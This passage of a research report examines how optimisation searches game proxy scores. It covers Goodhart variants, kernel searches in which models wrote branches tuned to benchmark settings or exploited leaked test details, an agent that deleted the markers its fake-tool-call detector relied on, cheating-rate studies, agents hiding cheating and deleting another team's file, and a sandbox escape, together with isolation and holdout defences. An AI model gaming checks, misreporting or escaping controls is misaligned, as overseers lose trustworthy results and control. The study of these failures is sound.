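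Something like this seems to have happened to the arxiv skill. In *feat*, a proposed change to the project's code, the contributor errusch (2026) reported that the optimiser had removed the skill's reference tables, example commands and detailed instructions. The score rose by 31.9%, although errusch says the skill had lost all its useful content. According to errusch, the score rose because shorter outputs had a higher density of keywords, as in the last column of the table.

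This is one contributor's report, and it probably doesn't apply to the original release, where a bug prevented the optimiser from changing the skill text. The same proposal fixes the bug, so the 31.9% presumably comes from a repaired version.

Contributors have proposed three repairs to the score:

- errusch replaces keyword overlap with a model judge that gives 40% of the marks for correctness, 30% for following the procedure and 30% for completeness. Its instructions tell it not to reward brevity over thoroughness. In a test, a terse output scored 0.18 and a detailed one 0.72, and the judge marked a compressed arxiv skill 0.06 below the original.
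- innoscoutpro (2026), in *fix*, keeps a score that needs no model calls but combines five signals: shared keywords, shared three-letter sequences, matching structure, length and variety of words. A model judge is available as an option.
- AIandI0x1, in *feat*, has a model judge score each holdout output three times, and compares the average change in score with how much the changes vary. On the arxiv skill, the score fell from 0.739 to 0.656, and the system rejected the new version.

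Under the second proposal, brevity would be harder to exploit, but an output that repeated the expected behaviour word for word should still score very well on the first four signals, which make up 85% of the score. The third mainly addresses noise. It can show that the judge consistently prefers one version, but not that the judge is right. It also kept a rewrite of another skill when the improvement was barely larger than the variation, on a holdout that appears to have had five cases.

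The maintainers had merged none of the contributors' three proposals by the end of May 2026. All three were open on 7 May, and theorydelta's *Hermes Agent’s self-improvement narrative is not supported by the current codebase* (2026) found on 31 May that the project's last commit was on 29 March, before the contributors made them.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 in the context of monetary policy. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. All four can occur in prompt optimisation, and they need different remedies.

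The regressional variant needs nothing more than noise. Suppose the score equals true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a bell curve. If $\bar{Q}$ is the average quality of the candidates, then the expected quality of a candidate with score $S$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S] = \bar{Q} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(S - \bar{Q})$$

where $\sigma_Q$ is the spread in true quality and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the size of the error. If prompts differ in true quality by about 3 points and the error is about 5 points, the fraction is 9/34. A prompt that scores 10 points above average is then probably only about 2.6 points better than average. It is still a sensible choice, so the harm here is mostly disappointment. Running more rollouts reduces it.

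In the extremal variant, the proxy works across the ordinary range of answers and fails outside it. Among normal answers of similar length, those that share more words with a good description may well be better. That relationship need not hold for the list of six keywords, which is not a normal answer. Long searches are more prone to this failure because they have more opportunity to move away from the examples that made the proxy look reasonable.

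In the causal variant, the proxy correlates with quality but does not cause it. Careful answers often have many citations, so a model judge may give higher marks to answers that cite more. A prompt that tells the executor to include at least ten citations will raise the marks, but it will not make the executor check its facts.

The adversarial variant involves someone whose goals differ from those of the people who chose the measure. For example, if a public library ranks skills by a model judge's scores, an author who wants downloads can add text that the judge is known to score highly. It is less clear whether this variant covers a proposer that writes a configuration fingerprint (code that recognises the test and treats it specially), because the proposer may have no goal beyond the one it was given, to raise the score.

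### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the problem for reinforcement learning, where a reward function scores the behaviour of a policy, a rule for choosing actions. With harnesses in place of policies, and $S$ and $Q$ for the proxy and true quality as before, $S$ is hackable over a set $\mathcal{H}$ if there are two harnesses $H$ and $H'$ in the set such that

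$$S(H') > S(H) \quad \text{and} \quad Q(H') < Q(H)$$

A search could therefore raise the score by moving from $H$ to $H'$ and end with a worse agent. The definition does not depend on intent, or on whether any search has found the pair.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is safe only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. A proxy that leaves out a few minor terms of the true reward is therefore hackable. For finite sets of policies, however, useful proxies can be safe. A search tests a finite number of harnesses, so a crude score may rank a dozen similar prompts correctly even though some untested prompt would exploit it. The risk grows as the search tests more candidates and more unusual ones.

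The definition requires quality to fall, so a search that raises the score but leaves quality unchanged does not meet it, even though such a search wastes the developers' resources.

### Measured divergences

Researchers can only see a proxy diverge from true quality if they also measure quality, or something much closer to it. Three projects from 2026 did this. None optimised prompts, but all used a search that kept whatever scored well on a proxy.

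The largest gap is in an illustration by Liu and colleagues, who used published measurements of a protein that glows green. They trained a predictor of brightness on versions close to the natural protein, froze it, and used it to guide a search through a wider range. As the search moved away from the training examples, the predicted brightness of the chosen versions rose to about 5.6, while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. This is a simple case of the extremal variant. Training the predictor on such a narrow range made a failure likely, so the example shows how the problem arises but not how common it is.

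Smith's DNA experiment, in which programs look for the short patterns that certain proteins attach to, has more data. The agents received scores from 15 synthetic test cases, and Smith later ran the saved programs on 53 sets of real DNA. In one run, the synthetic score climbed to 1.02 (it can exceed 1, apparently because of a speed bonus), while the score on real DNA rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. Another program with a synthetic score of 1.02 returned no patterns on real data. The best score on real DNA, 0.882, came from a run whose synthetic score never exceeded 0.84.

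A rising synthetic score did not always harm performance on real DNA. In the runs with the simplest prompt, which had the highest synthetic scores on average, the score on real DNA rose from 0.859 to 0.874 over part of the search. The harm appeared mainly near the top of the synthetic scale, where little real improvement was left to find.

Smith also tested whether repeated revision is necessary for this to happen. Agents in two further groups each wrote one program, with no feedback and no second attempt. In the first group of 114 programs, the one with the best synthetic score did badly on real DNA. Choosing the highest scorer from a larger sample therefore made the expected result worse, because the sample was more likely to include that program. A random 15 of the 114 would include it 13% of the time, and a random 100 would include it 88% of the time. The second group had no such program,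 and larger samples gave better results. Selection alone can therefore make synthetic scores and real performance diverge, but the evidence here is one bad program in one of two groups.

The third project, *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), changed a model's weights. In each round, eight agents tried different ways of training a 30-billion-parameter model for a public logic-puzzle competition. They measured progress on an internal set of puzzles and submitted to the competition's leaderboard.

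| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The internal score and the leaderboard score rose together for two rounds. In round 3, the agents raised accuracy on equation puzzles, the weakest category, from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The internal score rose by nine points, but the leaderboard score rose by only one. When the agents then gave these puzzles less weight in training, accuracy on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. In round 4, the system looked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score.

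Shi and colleagues present this change of strategy as the system's own discovery. That seems generous, because the system already had permanent instructions that the leaderboard was authoritative and that the gap between the two scores was a signal to watch. The final gain of 0.01 is also small enough to be noise, and they ran the campaign only once. The mismatch in round 3 is much clearer. It also shows that an early check on a proxy can mislead, because a comparison of the two scores after round 2 would have shown almost perfect agreement.

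### Refreshing the proxy

A search can occasionally take a true measurement and correct the proxy when the two disagree, so the proxy doesn't have to stay fixed.

Janus, the system that Liu and colleagues built, does this continuously. One language model writes candidate programs, and it also writes the proxies, as small programs that predict how a candidate will perform. Writing them as code lets the model include what it knows about the subject, such as the fact that a network suddenly starts losing data once traffic exceeds its capacity. Janus adjusts each proxy to fit the real results so far and then rates it by

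$$\text{rating} = a\,(1 - r) + b\,u + c\,v$$

Here $r$ is how far the proxy's top few choices fall short of the best known program, $u$ measures how well the proxy orders those choices, $v$ measures how well it orders all the programs, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights. The first two terms get most of the weight, because a proxy that finds the best few candidates is useful even if it is inaccurate about the rest. Proxies whose recommendations turn out well gain influence over later choices, and the others lose it.

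Janus also limits the damage a bad proxy can do. It uses the proxies only to choose which candidates get a real evaluation, and a candidate must pass that evaluation before it can become a parent or the final winner. Janus also sometimes evaluates candidates that the proxies have not ranked, in case the proxies all share a blind spot.

Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a search that used no proxy and ran a real evaluation on every candidate. The table shows how many real evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of the no-proxy search's final improvement.

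| Problem | Without a proxy | Janus | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charging | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Network queues | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Optical component | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Deliveries of perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The average reduction is 59.1%, but the reductions vary widely and the average comes from three runs per method. Rewriting the proxies seems to help more than only refitting them. When Liu and colleagues turned off rewriting, the final improvement fell by 13% on network queues and 34% on the optical component. A model judge that scored candidates from a list of past results did worse than Janus on all five problems. Liu and colleagues did not try Janus on the glowing protein, so nobody has shown that refreshing the proxies would have prevented that failure.

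Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had less control over the true measurement in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*. They entered a competition to predict how human cells respond when a gene is suppressed. The organisers allowed two official scores a day. The team's agents ran about 45 local evaluations a day on a proxy built from public data, and over 34 days they used 47 official scores to guide 4,550 experiments.

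The first proxy tested predictions on two kinds of cell that closely resembled the training data. It overstated the official score three times, and its correlation with that score was only 0.24. The agents switched to a kind of cell that, like the competition's, differed from the training data, and the correlation rose to 0.79. On day 16, an entry's official score rose while its proxy score fell. The agents traced this to data quality, since the proxy's cells had been measured in far more detail than the competition's. Randomly discarding part of the data raised the correlation to 0.88.

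People found one of the most important faults. The official score averages six measures, one of which is zero for any error above a threshold. Every entry had scored zero on that measure, so it didn't show whether a change had reduced the error. After a researcher pointed this out, the agents added the underlying error to the proxy as a separate goal, and the largest single gain of the campaign followed.

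The correlations overstate how useful the proxy was for everyday decisions. Entries improved over the month on both scores, and a shared upward trend produces a high correlation even if the proxy is poor at comparing two similar entries. Wang and colleagues also counted how often the proxy and the official score moved in the same direction from one entry to another. They did so in 2 of 6 cases with the first proxy and in 7 of 10 with the last, which simulated the competition's final round. One method passed the local tests on all four kinds of cell and then lowered the official score.

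Refreshing the proxy still kept the search useful for a month. The official score rose from 0.104 to 0.234, and the final entry scored 0.220 on new cells, a drop similar to those of other strong teams. No parallel campaign kept the first proxy, so there is no way to tell how much of the gain came from the repairs.

In all of these projects, a better measurement already existed, and the only difficulty was the resources needed to use it. A Hermes skill, however, has no official score. Before its developers could update a proxy, they would have to decide what counts as a good result and have people grade real outputs by that standard.

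## What does gaming look like when nobody asked for it?

When a proxy and a better measurement diverge, the numbers rarely show why. If the candidates are programs, people can look through the winner's code for the lines responsible. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, did this for a search in which three frontier models wrote programs without being told to game the score.

### The experiment

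Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor) and tried to make them faster. Ten of the 22 tasks were scientific calculations, such as simulating fluid flow, and the other twelve were building blocks of cryptography. Each task came with a written specification, a working kernel to start from, and three known settings, such as three problem sizes. A fourth setting, which was kept out of the search, had a new size, a different mathematical parameter or differently distributed data, depending on the task.

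In each round, the proposer received the specification, the best kernel so far and the results of its last attempt, and wrote one new kernel. The score of a kernel $K$ was

$$S(K) = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{3} f_i(K)\Big)^{1/3}\,\prod_{i=1}^{3} c_i(K)$$

Here $f_i$ is the kernel's speed in known setting $i$, as a fraction of what the hardware allows, and $c_i$ is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it isn't. A wrong output in any known setting therefore makes the whole score zero. A new kernel replaced the old one only if it scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego scored the final kernel on the unseen setting.

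A kernel receives the setting's parameters as inputs when it runs. It needs them for the calculation, but they also identify the setting. The specifications required kernels to work for any parameter values.

Gallego completed 65 searches, and 53 produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the starting one on the known settings. Of these wins, 16 (30%) did not transfer, meaning the kernel either gave wrong output on the unseen setting or was less than 5% faster there.

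### Four types of failure

The table gives one example of each type, with speeds relative to the starting kernel. The last row covers legitimate kernels.

| What happened | Cases | Example | Known settings | Unseen setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A branch tuned for the measured case | 9 | Opus 4.7, one step of a cryptographic proof | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong code on the unmeasured branch | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, checking values against a table | 36.5 | Wrong output |
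| A branch written for a disclosed test setting | 4, all counted as transfers | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a hash function | 10.4 | 15.7 |
| A strategy fitted to the measured data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting points into buckets | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| No room for improvement | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a number-theoretic transform | 1.40 | 1.01 |

In the proof task, one parameter is a degree $d$, which was 2 in every known setting and 3 in the unseen one. In the fourth round, Opus added a branch that works roughly like this:

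```
if (d == 2) {
    // three multiplications, written out by hand
} else {
    // a general loop for every other degree
}
```

This is a configuration fingerprint. The first branch made the kernel 8.14 times faster on the known settings. The unseen setting used the second branch, which the search had never timed, and ran 10% slower than the original kernel. The specification banned writing parameter values into the code as constants. Opus's kernel complied because it read $d$ from its input before comparing it with 2.

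Another kernel in this group had no such branch. Opus rewrote a multiplication routine to use a small lookup table, which more than doubled the kernel's speed in the known settings, where each thread used the routine three times. In the unseen setting, each thread used it 15 times, the tables no longer fitted in the processor's fastest memory, and the kernel ran at 34% of its original speed. Opus never mentioned the mode used in the unseen setting in its reasoning over ten rounds.

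Wrong code on an unmeasured branch can be an ordinary bug. Gemini wrote separate code for two number systems and used a wrong constant in the second. The known settings used only the first, so the search could not reveal the mistake. GPT-5.5 used the correct constant on the same task, and its kernel was 46 times faster on the known settings and 27 times faster on the unseen one.

The third type was possible because three of the twelve cryptography specifications accidentally revealed the unseen setting. One of them named the hash function that the final test would use and gave its parameters. Gemini's kernel checked for those parameters and ran a dedicated fast path when it found them. It passed the final test easily, so Gallego counts it as a transfer, along with three similar kernels. Adding these four to the failures and removing the two harmless cases brings the number of wins with a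 problem to 18 of 53 (34%).

The bucket-sorting kernel was overfitted to the known data, where points were spread evenly over the buckets. Gemini's design gave each bucket to a single worker. In the unseen data, one bucket received about 38% of the points, and the other workers had to wait for the one handling it. Opus chose a different design that also assumed an even spread, and its gain fell from 8.36 on the known data to 1.18 on the unseen data. That still counts as a transfer because it is above the 5% threshold.

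The scoring formula can also encourage overfitting. A geometric mean gives equal weight to relative gains in every setting, so a proposer can raise the score by working on whichever setting is easiest to speed up. In a simulation of magnetism, one of Opus's kernels became 4% slower on both of the larger known grids, but the search kept it because it ran faster on the smallest. The kernel was 6% slower than the original on the unseen grid.

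### Harmless failures and real improvements

In two of the 16 failures, the starting kernel was already close to the hardware's limit on the unseen setting, so a better kernel could not run much faster there. Neither failure involved gaming or overfitting.

The other 37 wins (70%) transferred, although this includes the four kernels that benefited from a disclosed setting. Some of the real improvements were large. On a task with points on an elliptic curve, Opus's kernel was 2.70 times faster on the known curve and 2.71 times faster on an unseen one, because it read everything about the curve from its inputs. A kernel can also branch on the setting without gaming the score. For example, Opus handled two sizes of hash with one well-tuned routine, with a gain of 17.3 on the known settings and 17.5 on the unseen one.

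Most of the failures were also mild. Two kernels gave wrong output, one ran at about a third of its original speed, and another ran at about a quarter. The other 12 ran within 12% of their original speed, so their users would mainly have lost the promised gain.

### What happened when Gallego removed the leak

Gallego reran the three tasks whose specifications leaked details of the unseen setting, using each of the three models. One set of nine searches used the original specifications, and the other used versions without those details.

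With the original text, four of the nine final kernels had a branch written for the unseen setting. When the details were removed from it, all four branches disappeared. One new branch appeared in another kernel, where GPT-5.5 tuned the code for each of several hash sizes, including the unseen one. That size is part of a public standard, so the model could have known of it without a leak. The kernel was 20.8 times faster on the unseen setting.

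Removing the leak had a clearer effect on the code than on the results. Seven of the nine kernels passed the final test with the leak, and eight passed without it. Gallego emphasises GPT-5.5's kernel for lattice cryptography, which ran at 2.31 times the original speed on the unseen setting with the leak and 0.68 times without it. But on the same task, removing the leak took Gemini's result from 0.54 to 2.17 and Opus's from wrong output to 2.29, although neither had written a special branch. Results evidently vary this much between searches anyway, so GPT-5.5's slowdown is weak evidence that the leak had been hiding a failure.

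### Limits, and what carries over to agents

All the searches ran on one type of chip, and the main results come from one search for each combination of task and model. If the 53 wins were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%. When Gallego repeated three of Opus's searches, one success recurred almost exactly and one of the original wins didn't recur. The repeat of the proof task again ended 11% below the original speed on the unseen setting, but this time there was no test for $d = 2$. Opus had instead tuned the arithmetic for one number system and neglected the other. Which trick a search finds therefore depends partly on chance.

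Classifying the failures took judgement. Claude Fable 5 assigned the types, and a second model, which had not seen its answers, chose the same type in 15 of 21 cases. The two models agreed on whether a case was harmless in 18 of the 21.

The 30% figure also shouldn't be applied to agent harnesses, because these kernels are programs for numerical calculation. A kernel's speed is easy to measure precisely, so a search can reliably reward a small trick that would disappear in the noise of an agent's score. Fast paths for common sizes are normal in this kind of programming, and the models were probably trained on many examples. A kernel also had only three known settings to fit, whereas a harness search usually scores dozens of tasks.

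The mechanism could still carry over, because a harness is code and can read its inputs. File names, the available tools or the format of a question may identify the benchmark. For instance, the harness for criminal cases described earlier chose its prompt by the number and length of a dataset's labels. Gallego considers the same types of failure plausible in agents but did not test this.

### An agent that removed its own detector

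One real example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Its developers asked it to solve the problem of faked tool use, where a model writes out a tool call and its result without running the tool.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that an agent scored highly on a check for faked tool calls without solving the problem. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated a tool call would tend to copy the markers too, so the checker counted any marker in the model's own text as a sign of faking. The agent found a modification that removed the markers, which left the checker with nothing to detect.

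Another lineage made some progress without gaming its score. It first improved the records of tool calls, then compared the model's text with those records and deleted any claims of tool use that had not happened. This is only a partial solution, because the model may still invent results that the harness has to catch.

The developers found that gaming was more frequent when the agent could see the scoring functions. Hiding the functions helps, but protecting the scorer is not enough if the agent controls the evidence that the scorer uses. In this case, the scorer relied on markers in code that the agent could edit.

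### Does intent matter?

Gallego argues that selection alone can produce gaming, because a kernel that is fast only in the measured settings scores as well as one that is fast everywhere. The lookup table and the wrong constant fit this account well, since neither seems to involve a plan to exploit the test. The failure among Smith's single-attempt DNA programs also supports it.

The models tailored some of the other kernels to the benchmark more deliberately. Opus described its branch as a fast path for "the benchmark case", and GPT-5.5 explained one of its choices by saying that the benchmark sizes were "already known". The prompt had told the models how the score worked, so they knew which cases counted and wrote code for them. They said so openly, which suggests they weren't trying to deceive anyone. The experiment had no comparison group writing kernels without a score to beat, so it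 can't show how much of this behaviour came from the search and how much would have happened anyway.

Models differ in how readily they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5, which had the best average results as a proposer in Ursekar and colleagues' benchmark, cheated in 14.1%. The figures are uncertain (the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but not by enough to explain a range from under 1% to over 60%.

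These tests involve agents doing tasks, not proposers rewriting harnesses, and they also count behaviour other than gaming a score, such as when an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was using. Still, the tests suggest that the choice of proposer affects how many gamed candidates a search can select from.

Even a low rate of cheating per candidate may not keep cheats out of a long search. Suppose a search tests 60 candidates, as a typical Meta-Harness search does, and each independently has a 0.8% chance of containing a cheat. The chance of at least one cheat is $1 - 0.992^{60}$, or about 38%. At 4.1% per candidate, it is about 92%. If the cheat raises the score, the search will tend to keep it. Gaming therefore depends on both how often the proposer writes cheats and how strongly the search selects for them, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

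Unclear instructions can also make a model look willing to cheat. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, had an earlier version of Astra play chess in a test of "your ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined the phrase as relying on one's own thinking, it used the engine in none of five attempts, and lost. Ambiguity doesn't explain why, under the original wording, the model never disclosed the engine in its final report.

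A model's written reasoning gives an incomplete picture of its intent. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of cheating episodes include an explicit rationale, which often presents the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Models often did not reason about the cheating in writing, according to a passage that CyberScoop quotes, and did not reliably admit it when asked. A reasoning trace with no sign of a plan to cheat is therefore poor evidence that the model had no such plan.

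A model's readiness to cheat also depends on what it has seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with over 20,000 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. With an empty record, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The effect lasted when agents moved to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

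This is a concern for systems such as Meta-Harness that show the proposer the code of every earlier candidate. One gamed candidate could serve as an example for later ones, even if it scored poorly. Hiding the failures would deprive proposers of information they learn a lot from, and somebody would first have to identify which candidates were gamed. Vaid studied agents working together on shared problems, so the size of the effect in a harness search is unknown.

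Once a bad harness has been selected, it does the same harm whether or not the gaming was intentional. Intent matters more for prevention, because closing a loophole may be enough if the search found it by chance, whereas a proposer that is trying to pass by any means will probably look for another.

### Keeping the scorer out of reach

Telling models not to cheat only partly works. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found that the strictest of several warnings reduced how often 22 models cheated on a security benchmark from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the models cheated more. The rule against fixed values in the kernel specifications also fell short, because Opus followed its wording but defeated its purpose.

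The alternative is to make tampering impossible. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls the evaluator the component most exposed to gaming, and treats which operations a system has and who may use them as separate design choices. A system can then include a scorer without giving the proposer any control over it.

Ursekar and colleagues built their benchmark on this principle. The proposer works in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can read the development tasks and evaluation results but edit only the harness. Each rollout runs in its own temporary sandbox with limited privileges. All language model calls, from both the proposer and the agent under test, go through a gateway that counts tokens and allows only approved models, which blocks the model swaps that Lin and colleagues warned about. The proposer may request up to 100 evaluations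 on each of the development and validation sets. It can't raise that limit because the code that enforces it is outside the proposer's sandbox. The holdout and the passwords for the model providers are also outside it.

An arrangement like this could also have prevented the Darwin Gödel Machine's trick if it had covered the log. When a component outside the agent's code runs the tools and records each call, a candidate can change how it describes its tool use, but not the record that the checker compares with that description.

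The barriers are software and can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an offline sandbox and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to Faisal, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Developers who rely on isolation therefore need to test it against the proposer they plan to use.

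Isolation also doesn't stop the proposer from writing a harness that treats the measured cases specially. Evaluators can make this harder by removing benchmark names, task numbers and other identifying details from what the harness receives, and by checking that the instructions don't describe the holdout. But they can't remove details the agent needs for the task, such as the degree $d$ in the proof calculation. The models in Gallego's experiment could not edit the scorer or see any result from the unseen setting, and every fingerprint was in code they were allowed to write.

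## How far can a held-out score be trusted after many rounds of selection?

A fresh holdout exposes gains that depend on the particular cases used in the search. Answers that the proposer copied from the development cases into a prompt won't help with new questions. Code that treats the measured settings specially, as in the GPU experiment, won't help with a new setting unless the proposer guessed it. A candidate that won by luck can't be expected to be lucky again. The holdout must be new to the search for this to work, but developers who dislike their first result are often tempted to reuse the same holdout.

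### How lucky is the best candidate?

Suppose a search produces 20 candidates, all with a true accuracy of 0.50, and scores each on 50 tasks. Each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/50} \approx 0.07$. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-scoring candidate should score about 0.63. The search appears to have gained 13 points, but that candidate's expected score on fresh tasks is still 0.50.

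For $K$ equally good candidates with true accuracy $p$, each scored on $n$ tasks, the winner's expected score is roughly

$$p + \kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve. The table uses $p = 0.50$.

| Candidates | $\kappa_K$ | Winner's score, 50 tasks | Winner's score, 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
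| 20 | 1.87 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

With 20 candidates, using six times as many tasks reduces the excess from 13 points to about 5. Testing more candidates increases the excess, but slowly.

When candidates differ in true accuracy, part of the winner's lead is real, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. If their true accuracies also have a spread of 0.07, the highest-scoring of 20 candidates will score about 0.69 on 50 tasks but have a true accuracy of about 0.59.

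For some searches, it is realistic to assume that the candidates are equally good. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines 152 candidates from 12 runs of prompt optimisers. After a correction for selection, the best candidate in each run scored on average 0.001 lower than the one the optimiser returned, and the interval excludes an advantage of more than 0.011 for the best candidate. The paper calls the candidates within a run practically equivalent.

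### Measurements from real searches

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection inflated scores in searches where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. Each search ran for 20 rounds with four rewrites per round, and every round used the same questions to choose between them. With 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 held-out ones. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

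They found the same problem in GEPA's validation scores. On two tasks, sorting questions by type and sorting requests from bank customers, GEPA's scores on 16 validation cases showed gains of 38.8 and 18.8 points, while the real gains were 19.2 and 1.2. When GEPA started from its own best program, it reported a gain of 25 points on each task, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. GEPA uses these scores internally. Agrawal and colleagues published results from separate test sets, so this bias does not affect their headline figures.

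A larger validation set gives a more accurate score but doesn't always lead to a better prompt, because each candidate takes more evaluations to test. With 256 validation cases, GEPA had found only three candidates after 1,000 evaluations, and its real gains were about the same as with 16 cases. But in Hu and Tang's own searches, which ran for a fixed number of rounds, the larger set raised the smaller model's real gain on question sorting from 13.7 to 24.2 points.

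If luck inflated the current best prompt's score, the search may also reject real improvements in later rounds, because each new candidate must beat that score on the same questions. Hu and Tang saw signs of this but did not isolate the effect.

The role of luck is harder to measure when the two sets of cases may differ in difficulty, as Ursekar and colleagues point out about the 115 of 162 runs whose final harness fell short of the best validation score. Choosing the winner on separate validation cases is only a partial remedy. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, doing so improved held-out results in some of the 16 Meta-Harness settings but still left a gap between search and test scores.

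### Why a reused holdout becomes part of the search

Suppose a developer scores a harness on the holdout, dislikes the result, makes a change and scores it again. After 20 rounds, the developer picks the best-scoring version, so the selection example above now applies to the holdout. Each result has also influenced the next change, which statisticians call adaptive data analysis. The usual error formulas assume that the candidate is independent of the test cases, which is no longer true.

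In theory, if somebody fixes $k$ candidates in advance and scores them on $n$ cases, the largest error grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. If each candidate can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow much faster, as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate the faster growth with an attack on machine learning competitions, where participants submit predicted labels and see a score on a public leaderboard. The participant submits many random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and submits the majority vote of the kept lists for each label. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random lists, the final submission should score about 61% on the hidden labels but 50% on any others, because the participant has learned nothing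 about the problem.

The same thing can happen without an attack. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a careful analyst with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label on the training set, and kept only those with a similar correlation on the holdout. A classifier built from 500 of them scored over 63% on both sets and 50% on fresh data. The holdout could no longer provide a fair final score because the analyst had used it to choose the attributes, even though checking them this way seems like good practice.

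### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets people consult a holdout many times. The developer can see everything about the training set (the search cases, for a harness) but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm. For each candidate, it does the following:

1. Compute the candidate's average score on the search cases and on the holdout.
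2. Compare the gap between the two averages with a threshold, such as four points, plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, return the average from the search cases. The developer learns only that the two averages roughly agree.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, return the holdout average with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

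The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. Here the noise limits each holdout case's influence on the answers, which makes it hard to fit a candidate to those cases.

Until the budget runs out, every answer is guaranteed, with high probability, to be within a chosen tolerance of the candidate's true average, no matter how the developer chooses the candidates. Candidates that do not overfit use almost none of the budget, so the number of questions can be exponential in the size of the holdout.

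In the simulation with random data, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. When 20 of the attributes did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. However, the simulation used less noise than the proof requires. With the proof's constants, answering 100 questions to within 10 points at 95% confidence requires a holdout of about 1.4 million cases, even if the budget allows only one overfitted candidate. Dwork and colleagues say these values are not meant for direct use. Even the simulation's looser settings are unsuitable for a typical agent benchmark, because with 100 holdout tasks the training and holdout averages will often differ by more than four points by chance.

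### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own solution is a leaderboard that shows the best score so far and changes it only when a new submission beats it by a fixed margin. The new score is rounded to a multiple of that margin. With a margin of 0.05, the displayed score can change only about 20 times, however many submissions somebody makes. A participant never finds out that one random list scored 50.4% and another 49.7%, which is the information that the majority-vote attack requires.

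For $k$ submissions and $n$ cases, the displayed score differs from the true score of the best submission so far by at most a constant times $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, with high probability. This guarantee is narrower than Thresholdout's because it gives no estimate for submissions that don't improve on the best. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can reduce the worst-case error below the order of $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$, even if all submissions are fixed in advance.

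A practical version of the Ladder replaces the fixed margin with the standard error of the difference between two submissions. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, and the top ten barely changed. Under the majority-vote attack, the ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed small.

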